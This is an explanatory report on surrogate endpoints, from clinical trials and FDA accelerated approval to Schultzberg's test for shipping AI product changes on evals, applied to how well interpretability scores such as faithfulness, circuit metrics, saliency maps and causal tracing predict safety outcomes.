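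Predictions from a surrogate with a high R-squared can still be too imprecise to be useful. For one ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, Buyse and colleagues predicted a survival effect of 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, and the observed effect was 0.14. But the prediction had a standard error of 0.13, so the trial's surrogate results alone could not have shown that the treatment improved survival.

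The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval for the effect on the outcome lies above zero, so that it predicts a real benefit (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006, *Surrogate threshold effect*). The interval allows for three kinds of error: the new trial measures its effect on the surrogate imprecisely, the line relating the two effects is only estimated from earlier trials, and individual trials would scatter around that line even if it were known exactly. A surrogate is useful if treatments often exceed the threshold, but useless in practice, whatever its R-squared, if the threshold is larger than any effect yet observed.

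Extending the line to a new kind of treatment still requires what Buyse and colleagues call a "leap of faith", based mainly on biological reasons to expect the new treatment to behave like the older ones.

### A worked example with invented trials

The six trials below are invented. Each compares a drug with a placebo and, to keep the arithmetic simple, measures both effects exactly.

| Trial | Improvement in surrogate (points) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
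|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 |

The line that fits best is ΔT = ΔS − 2, and the trial-level R-squared is 0.90. A new drug that improves the surrogate by 5 points should therefore prevent 3 deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% prediction interval is

(ΔS − 2) ± 2.78 × √2 × √(1 + 1/6 + (ΔS − 7)²/70).

Here √2 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, 7 is the average improvement in the surrogate, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a line fitted to six points. For the drug that improves the surrogate by 5 points, the interval runs from 1.3 extra deaths to 7.3 deaths prevented, so the drug might be harmful. For a drug that improves it by 9 points, the interval runs from 2.7 to 11.3 deaths prevented.

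The lower end of the interval reaches zero at an improvement of about 6.3 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. Three of the six drugs exceeded it. With an unlimited number of earlier trials and the same scatter around the line, the threshold would fall to about 4.8 points, still above the 2 points at which the line itself crosses zero.

Suppose a seventh drug, of a new type, improves the surrogate by 11 points. The line predicts that it will prevent 9 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 4.4 to 13.6. Instead, the drug causes 4 extra deaths per 1,000, because it also does harm in a way the other six did not. Including this trial reduces the R-squared from 0.90 to 0.12. The researchers could not have foreseen this from the first six trials. Doctors were in roughly the same position with torcetrapib.

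### Schultzberg's test for changes to AI products

Companies that build products on language models also choose between quick and slow measurements. An offline evaluation, or eval, scores a system's outputs on a fixed set of tasks, often with another language model as the judge. An A/B test gives the old version to some users and the new version to others, and compares the outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify, uses trial-level surrogacy to work out when a company can safely skip the A/B test. The paper treats each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, as one trial.

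He distinguishes four levels at which an eval can be valid.

| Level | What researchers compare | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Individual outputs | Whether the judge agrees with people |
| Cross-system | Whole models | Whether the eval ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one A/B test | Whether the change affects users only through the score |
| Trial | Changes to the product | Whether effects on the score predict effects on users |

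Developers usually check the first two levels, but the decision to release a change depends on the fourth. In ordinary evals, nobody can check even the unit level, because the eval scores outputs while the A/B test records what users do, so no single user has both measurements.

Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In the first case, every change affects users entirely through the surrogate, so Prentice's criterion holds in every trial. Each change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 points. A higher surrogate is good for users in half of the trials and bad in the other half, and the final effect is always +1 or −1. Whether the surrogate rose by 1 or 2 points therefore doesn't predict whether the change helped.

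In the second case, each change raises the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on one predicts the effect on the other perfectly. Within each trial, however, users with higher surrogate readings do no better than others who received the same version. Prentice's criterion fails because the surrogate is only a noisy sign of which version a user received. Buyse and colleagues would also reject this surrogate, because its individual-level R-squared is 0. For Schultzberg's purposes, though, it is ideal. Schultzberg's position seems right for familiar kinds of change, because only the effects matter to the decision. For a new kind of change, a link among individuals is at least some reason to think the relationship will carry over.

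Noise can hide a strong relationship between effects. If researchers calculate R-squared directly from noisy estimates, the result tends towards

κ(S) × κ(T) × R²,

where R² describes the true effects and each κ is a reliability, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's running example, an imaginary customer-support agent, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so κ(S) = 4/5 = 0.8. For the effects on users, both variances are 0.09, so κ(T) = 0.5. A true R-squared of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

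Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise from the observed variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.37 too low and the corrected one averaged 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates were still often off by 0.1 or 0.2.

The method then gives a rule much like the surrogate threshold effect. In the customer-support example, a company that accepts a 10% risk of releasing a useless or harmful change can release any change that improves the eval by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop any that worsens it by at least 3.02. Only a fifth of changes move the eval that much, so the company still needs to A/B test the rest, even with a true R-squared of 0.6.

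Two other problems can make an eval look better or worse than it is. A judge that treats the old and new versions slightly differently can reverse the result. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, a judge that is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent decline of 0.25, and adding more tasks doesn't correct the error. Combining different kinds of change can also create a relationship that doesn't exist within any one kind. Schultzberg describes two groups of changes, each with an R-squared of 0, that have an R-squared of 0.81 when combined, because one group has larger average effects on both measures.

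His real data come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. He used 183 comparisons, each from a separate test. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected R-squared was only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could be released without a test only if its rating improved by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 comparisons would have needed an A/B test.

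This is weak evidence about evals in general, since a clear headline may well attract fewer clicks than a teasing one. Schultzberg knew about this mismatch and found it useful because it shows that a precise measurement can have almost no predictive value. An eval designed to predict clicks might do much better.

A company that starts releasing changes based on eval scores alone stops collecting the data that would show whether the scores still predict outcomes. It still runs A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but not on the high-scoring changes it releases. Schultzberg therefore recommends also running A/B tests on a random sample of the high-scoring changes, as audits.

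He simulated a company whose developers begin to game the eval, so that raising the score past a certain point makes things worse for users. Without audits, 31% of the changes released based on eval scores were useless or harmful, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. The company's remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs. When the company audited 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96% of runs. A lower audit rate would take longer to detect it.

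### The terms of a trial applied to interpretability

Schultzberg's approach carries over to interpretability fairly directly, with a change of method in place of a change to a product.

| Clinical term | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Trial | A controlled comparison of two methods that measures both the score and the outcome |
| Treatment | Using method B instead of method A |
| Patient | A model under examination |
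| Surrogate | An internal score, such as a faithfulness score or a feature-quality score |
| Outcome | A safety outcome, such as whether the developer finds a hidden fault before release |

For example, one trial might compare two methods, A and B, for training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers would measure how much method B reduces reconstruction error (ΔS) and how many more faulty models a safety team catches with it (ΔT). After a few dozen such trials, each comparing a different pair of methods, they could calculate a trial-level R-squared and a surrogate threshold effect, the reduction in reconstruction error that would justify adopting a new method without testing it on the outcome.

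Prentice's criterion would be harder to apply. Some scores, such as a probe's accuracy, are measured separately for each model under examination. But a researcher may calculate an autoencoder's reconstruction error once, on a large body of text, and then use the autoencoder in many investigations of the same model. Because the score is the same for all of these investigations, it cannot explain why one succeeded and another failed.

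If researchers compare 20 methods with the same baseline on the same models, an unlucky baseline result affects all 20 comparisons, so they have fewer than 20 independent trials. Schultzberg kept only one comparison from each Upworthy test for this reason. Researchers should also decide in advance which methods to analyze together. If probes have better scores than autoencoders and also catch more faults, a combined analysis could find a strong relationship even if the score cannot distinguish a good probe from a bad one.

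Published results may also be a misleading sample, since researchers have more reason to write up a method that improves its score. Schultzberg shows that the noise correction can be badly wrong when a record includes only changes that passed an earlier screen. In one of his examples, a true R-squared of 0.6 appears as 1.

Noise in the outcome works in the opposite direction, and it could be severe because serious faults are rare. Suppose researchers measure scores perfectly but safety outcomes with a reliability of 0.1. A true R-squared of 0.6 would then appear as 0.06, and a useful score would look worthless. A weak correlation between scores and outcomes is therefore poor evidence against a score unless researchers report how precisely they measured both effects.

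Researchers can reduce this noise by using a proxy task such as AuditBench as the outcome, because they can repeat it as many times as their resources allow. The R-squared would then measure how well a score predicts success at the proxy task. Researchers would still need trials that measure both proxy-task success and a safety outcome to test whether the first predicts the second.

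## How regulators decide which surrogates to accept

For many diseases, researchers have run too few trials to calculate a reliable trial-level R-squared, but regulators still have to decide whether a drug that improves a surrogate can go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the best-supported surrogates as evidence that a drug works. It accepts some weaker ones on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit. For most cancer drugs approved on this condition, no trial has yet shown longer survival, though a few have given patients many thousands of extra years of life.

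### The FDA's three grades

The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates by the evidence that they predict a benefit to patients.

| Grade | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still testing whether it predicts a benefit | No approval |
| Reasonably likely | Strong biological or epidemiological reasons, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, with a further trial required |
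| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Traditional approval |

Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate. Systolic blood pressure is a validated surrogate for stroke, so a company with a new blood pressure drug can run a smaller, faster trial than if it had to count strokes. In tuberculosis, the FDA has treated the disappearance of bacteria from a patient's sputum as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will clear up.

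Regulators have to use judgement to decide whether a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. According to the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, the best support usually comes from studies in which treatments that change the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. This is close to trial-level surrogacy. Such data are often missing for rare diseases, and the FDA then relies more on animal studies, epidemiology and knowledge of how the disease works. A measurable effect is not enough, because a drug can bring down a fever without treating the infection that causes it. The guidance sets no general standard for how much clinical evidence a surrogate needs, because the FDA thinks this varies too much from case to case.

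The size of the effect on the surrogate matters too, as FDA staff argued over Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Patients with this disease make almost none of the protein dystrophin, while those with a milder related disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Patients in the trials had less than 1%, but the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in 2016. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that the manufacturer missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

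A surrogate in this grade can also fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. The FDA's examples include a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre in people with sickle cell disease. In 2019 the FDA gave accelerated approval for the disease to Oxbryta, which raises haemoglobin. Later data showed that patients taking it had more of the painful crises the disease causes and a greater risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

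### Why acceptance depends on the context of use

The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a particular context of use, meaning a specific disease, type of treatment and decision. This is because a surrogate's validity can differ between contexts. For example, progression-free survival predicts overall survival fairly well in advanced colorectal cancer, but in breast cancer bevacizumab doubled progression-free survival without clearly extending patients' lives. A systematic review cited in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* found that the trial-level validity of progression-free survival varied with the treatment and the cancer's location and stage.

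One likely reason is that some patients live long after their tumours start to grow again. In the bevacizumab trial, median overall survival on chemotherapy alone was more than four times median progression-free survival, which left plenty of time for later treatments to affect survival. In some trials, patients in the comparison group also switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which can hide a real survival benefit.

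Even blood pressure's validity as a surrogate can depend on the type of treatment. A meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants supports using blood pressure as a surrogate, but all of those trials tested drugs. CONSORT-Surrogate notes that researchers need more evidence before assuming the same relationship holds for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves that supply the kidneys.

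The FDA tolerates more uncertainty when a disease is deadly and patients have no good alternative. The law requires it to consider both factors when granting accelerated approval.

An interpretability score would need similar limits. If probe accuracy predicted how many flattering models auditors catch, that would not justify using it to choose a probe for detecting deliberate deception. It would be even weaker evidence about whether a developer can safely release a model without other tests.

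### Accelerated approval from first trial to final decision

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. A drug qualifies only if it treats a serious condition and meets a need that existing treatments do not. The company first runs a trial to show that the drug affects a surrogate or early clinical measure that is reasonably likely to predict the final benefit. These trials tend to be small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that later became permanent. The median trial behind them had 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 trials had no comparison group.

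By the day of approval, the FDA must set conditions for a confirmatory trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. This trial should generally measure how patients feel, function or survive. Until the trial is finished, the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefits. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. It can withdraw the approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe and effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

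The confirmatory trial is the weak point of accelerated approval, because a company already selling the drug has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join. Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, received accelerated approval in 2009, and its confirmatory trial will not be complete until 2030. In 2022 a government inspector found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those drugs had trials past their original completion dates.

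Congress responded in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and it intends to do so with limited exceptions. Companies must report on their progress about every six months instead of every year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals.

Older approvals suggest that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. Among the cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial had already begun and 5.6 years when it had not. Some of this difference may be because companies start trials sooner for promising drugs. Withdrawal has become faster, a trend that began before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs in which the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024.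 Contested withdrawals took 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, before the reform and seven months for the cancer drug Pepaxto afterward.

Starting confirmatory trials early is harder for small companies. The maker of a drug for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 people in the United States, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher that it would receive only once the drug was approved.

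### The dispute over aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. According to a long-standing hypothesis, these plaques trigger inflammation that damages neurons, so removing them should slow patients' mental decline.

A surrogate normally stands in for outcome data that researchers do not yet have, but they already had some for aducanumab when the FDA accepted a surrogate for it. The FDA's advisory committee had considered the evidence that the drug helped patients and voted against traditional approval. The agency then used accelerated approval, with plaque clearance as the surrogate, and three committee members resigned. Critics asked how a surrogate could justify approval when the direct evidence had fallen short. A congressional investigation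 later raised the possibility that the FDA had used the pathway to get around its normal standard.

The case for using some surrogate was reasonable, because Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, patients had few treatments, and doctors can measure plaque. Inadequate evidence of a benefit also doesn't prove that there is none. But Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that have gone through large trials, and only lecanemab and donanemab showed signs of slowing decline. Removing plaque may therefore help in some circumstances, but we can't predict that a drug will benefit patients just because it removes plaque.

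Aducanumab initially cost $56,000 a year. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, decided to cover it and similar antibodies only on condition that researchers collected more evidence about patients' outcomes.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. It might test an auditing tool, find no clear increase in the number of faults caught, and adopt the tool anyway because its explanations had a high faithfulness score.

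### How often later trials confirmed a benefit

Three recent reviews have followed cancer drugs after accelerated approval. They count approved uses rather than drugs, since the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a review by Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim of uses that had at least five years for confirmatory trials. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), Naci, Shahzad and colleagues looked for evidence of longer survival. Tibau and colleagues covered the longest period.

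| Review | Approved uses | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AACR | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% showed a clinical benefit |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% showed longer survival |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 33% of converted uses showed longer survival |

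The reviews cover many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also don't show that the remaining drugs are useless. Naci and colleagues found trial evidence against a survival benefit for 33% of uses, but for another 37% the effect on survival was still unknown. Some drugs may also improve patients' lives without prolonging them. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' review reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

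More troublingly, at least nine of the 46 approvals in Cliff's review became permanent without a demonstrated clinical benefit. The FDA converted 29 of them, but only 20 of the 46 had shown a benefit. This can happen because many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate. Across all 48 conversions in the review's wider sample, the supporting evidence was progression-free survival in 44% of cases and overall survival in 40%. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage. A second surrogate may be better than the first, but the trial still doesn't show whether the drug has a clinical benefit.

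### How strong the accepted surrogates are

Joshua Wallach led a review of 37 surrogates for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). The researchers took the surrogates from the FDA's published table of those that companies can use to seek approval. They then searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared treatments' effects on a surrogate with their effects on a clinical outcome.

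The researchers found no meta-analyses for 22 of the 37 surrogates. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. Only 59 pairs had a reported correlation or R-squared. Of these, 10 had at least one result that the researchers classed as strong, meaning a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R-squared of at least 0.72.

A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be good, since some diseases have had too few trials to combine. But a doctor reading the FDA's table could not tell which surrogates were well supported. Jordan (2024) reports in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers* that Wallach suggested adding a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or a note if no studies exist.

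Researchers have studied cancer surrogates more, with mixed results. CONSORT-Surrogate cites a systematic review in which 23% of the surrogates used in trials had a correlation of at least 0.85 with overall survival, and 52% had one of 0.7 or less (an R-squared of 0.49 or less).

### Reporting rules for trials that use surrogates

Researchers do not always tell readers how good their surrogate is. Of 109 trials published in 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the primary outcome, only 37 discussed its validity. Two guidelines now recommend doing so. SPIRIT-Surrogate applies to the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate to the report they publish afterwards.

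CONSORT-Surrogate has 11 items. Researchers should say in the abstract that the primary outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces. They should explain why they used the surrogate, give the evidence that it is valid, and say whether that evidence applies to the same disease, treatment and population. They should also say whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit, much as the surrogate threshold effect requires. In the discussion, they should cover whether the trial was long and large enough to reveal harms, and how they plan to check the final outcome.

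Another item covers whether researchers told participants before they enrolled that the trial would measure a surrogate. The guideline's developers could not find a published trial report that reported this well, so they adapted a passage from a protocol.

These rules require disclosure, so a trial can comply fully while reporting that nobody has validated its surrogate. Disclosing this still helps readers, and interpretability researchers could adopt most of the items with little effort.

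The project behind the two guidelines also produced Ciani, Manyara and colleagues' *A framework for the definition and interpretation* of surrogate endpoints. The project's researchers surveyed how trial participants, clinicians, regulators and payers understand the term. They call the outcome a surrogate replaces the "target outcome" and define it as one of direct interest to the people concerned. They also expect a surrogate to predict harms as well as benefits, whereas the FDA's definition mentions only benefits.

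### What patients lose by waiting

The main argument for surrogates is that waiting for the final outcome also causes deaths. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck estimates that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under traditional approval.

Naci and colleagues estimated the benefit across all 90 cancer uses in their sample. They took each drug's effect on survival from clinical trials and applied it to the Medicare patients who received the drug from its accelerated approval until that approval was converted to regular approval or withdrawn, or until the end of 2020. About 179,000 people received early access, and by the end of 2022 they had gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months each.

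The gains were very uneven. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the total. The researchers estimated no gain for 41 of the 90 uses and a loss for four. They assumed no gain where survival data were missing, so the total may be too low. A programme can therefore do a lot of good even if most of its approvals fail to extend life, provided that the failures are mostly useless rather than harmful and the successes are large. The same may not be true of interpretability tools, because a useless tool could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

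*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked at outcomes in ordinary practice during early access. For most of the drugs studied in solid tumours, patients did better than those on existing treatments. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't. Three of the four researchers worked for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs.

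Naci and colleagues estimated that early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. Breast cancer drugs that did not extend life spent more than twice as long awaiting a final decision as those that did. When the researchers capped early access in their estimate at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the overall cost fell to about $179,000 per year gained. This supports finishing confirmatory trials quickly more than it supports making every patient wait for them.

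## Faithfulness scores for explanations and circuits

In the FDA's terms, most interpretability scores are still candidate surrogates, because nobody has shown that they predict a benefit. Researchers have studied faithfulness (how well an explanation matches what the model computes) for longer than most of the others. When they have compared faithfulness scores with something practical, the relationship has usually been weak. The scores also depend a good deal on how researchers calculate them.

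### Deletion and retention tests

Many explanations of a model's answer rank the parts of its input, such as the words in a review or the pixels in a photo, by how much they mattered. In a deletion test, researchers remove the top-ranked parts and measure how far the model's output falls. If the model relied on those parts, the fall should be large. In a retention test, they keep only the top-ranked parts, and the output should barely change.

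Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use a deletion measure suited to a language model that chooses between two answers. They start with the log-odds, ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no), for an input x. The effect of deleting part i is then

Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, which gives log-odds of 2.20. Removing one sentence from the input lowers the probability to 0.6 and the log-odds to 0.41, a deletion effect of 1.79. When the input is only that sentence, the probability is 0.85 and the log-odds are 1.73. The explanation that the model relied on this sentence does well on both tests.

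A researcher can cut a sentence from a text, but each pixel deleted from an image must be replaced with some value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. Suppose a model outputs 2a + 3b, and an input has a = 4 and b = 3. Across typical inputs, a averages 1 and b averages 3. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 8, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 9, so b appears more important. If each is replaced with its average instead, the output falls by 6 for a and doesn't change for b, so a appears more important.

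| Replacement value | Fall in output when a is deleted | Fall in output when b is deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 0 |

Replacing each number with zero makes b look slightly more important than a. Replacing each with its average gives b no importance, because b already has its average value. Both results are correct, since the first method measures how much the output depends on each number and the second measures what sets this input apart from a typical one.

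Some explanation methods use a replacement value in their own calculations, and they score better on deletion tests that use the same value. A photo with blank patches may also differ so much from the training data that this alone lowers the classifier's output. One remedy is to retrain the classifier after each round of deletions, but the score then describes the retrained classifiers, not the original.

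Deletion tests can at least expose weaker explanations. Researchers have often treated attention, the weights a language model uses to draw on earlier words, as a sign of what influenced its output. Chlenski's team deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 yes-or-no questions and compared eleven models. Attention was very similar across open models, with a median R-squared of 0.90. But for the median pair of open models, attention in one explained 0.5% or less of the variation in the other's deletion effects. Those effects were partly predictable, since deletion effects in one open model explained about 40% of the variation in another's.

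### Circuit faithfulness and replacement values

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In the most studied example, the language model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

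faithfulness = (F(correct) − F(incorrect)) / (M(correct) − M(incorrect)) × 100%.

Here M is the full model's raw score for an answer, and F is the score after the replacement.

The replacement values matter here too. Suppose a full model scores the right answer, "yes", 5 points above "no", and the contributions of its components add up. The circuit contributes 3 points. Component X, outside the circuit, contributes 1 on every prompt. Component Y, also outside, contributes 1 on this prompt, 0 on average, and −2 on an altered prompt where the right answer is "no".

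| Replacement for X and Y | Circuit | X | Y | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Average over many prompts | 3 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Activations from the altered prompt | 3 | 1 | −2 | 40% |

The faithfulness scores of real circuits also depend on how they are measured. The researchers who found the GPT-2 circuit scored it at 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested it with other reasonable methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Replacing individual connections instead of whole components, which fits the original hypothesis better, raised the median score well above 100%. Using activations from altered prompts instead of average activations lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. Miller and his co-authors also compared seven earlier studies and found that no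 two had used the same method.

A faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average before or after comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one by 5 points on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 4 and 2. Both sets of margins average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. A circuit can therefore score 100% without matching the full model on any prompt. The GPT-2 circuit roughly matched the full model on average, but its scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

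Miller and colleagues also examined two tiny models built from known programs, so the right circuit should have been clear. In one model, one connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys this information, which implies that the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing them with activations from another input changes nothing, which implies that it doesn't. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on these models, but all three recovered the right circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it using the same kind of replacement as the methods. A faithfulness score therefore has little meaning unless researchers report how they calculated it.

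Researchers can also disable the circuit itself and check that the model fails at the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that a circuit can do well on this test without being specific to its task. They extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and science questions. With one standard method and circuits made of large components, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

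Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for large components. The results also depended on the method used to find circuits. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their components, less than the 56% shared by circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

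A model may use the same parts for many tasks, so the overlap isn't necessarily an error. But a safety team that disabled such a "deception circuit" might damage much of the model's other behaviour, and the team could not have foreseen this from a high score on the deception task.

### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. Researchers often judged these maps by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement: a map should change if the model changes.

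In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed even when the whole network was random. Simple gradient maps and ordinary Grad-CAM maps did change. A third group, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

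In the second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some saliency maps of these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and his co-authors pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images confounded these results. On images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. So the 2018 result is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than it first seemed. The paper still accepts the test's principle that a map that doesn't depend on the model is no use for debugging it.

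### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model carries a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model answers "Seattle" with probability 0.923. A researcher then adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle" as the model represents them, and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, the researcher runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original activations at one place in the model:

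tracing effect = P(correct | noise, activations restored) − P(correct | noise).

This is a kind of retention test inside the model. If restoring the activations in one layer makes the model output "Seattle" again, those activations evidently carry the fact.

Researchers had used tracing results to choose which layers to edit to change a model's answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this works for individual facts. They used the editing method ROME to overwrite each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at several layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

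ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In this wider set of experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the clearest relationships between tracing and editing success came from an artificial task they designed to resemble tracing, with the same noise added to the prompt.

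They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact, and only some happen to. If so, an edit to one layer can override information in others. Tracing may therefore correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to changing it, much as PSA is useful for diagnosis but not as a surrogate. The experiments covered only short factual statements and two models that are old and small by current standards, so the results may differ for later models or other kinds of knowledge.

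### User studies of explanations

The most direct way to test whether explanations are useful is to give them to people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students to predict the answers of two classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that guessed whether people earned more than $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and tried again. In another test, they predicted how the classifier would respond to an edited input, first without an explanation of its original answer and then with one. The classifiers were wrong on half of the items, so students could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

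Across 2,166 responses, two of the five explanation methods produced a clear improvement. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple formula, raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that compares each input to a typical example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points. Both estimates had a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The analysis included 20 overlapping comparisons, so chance could easily have produced one of these results. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

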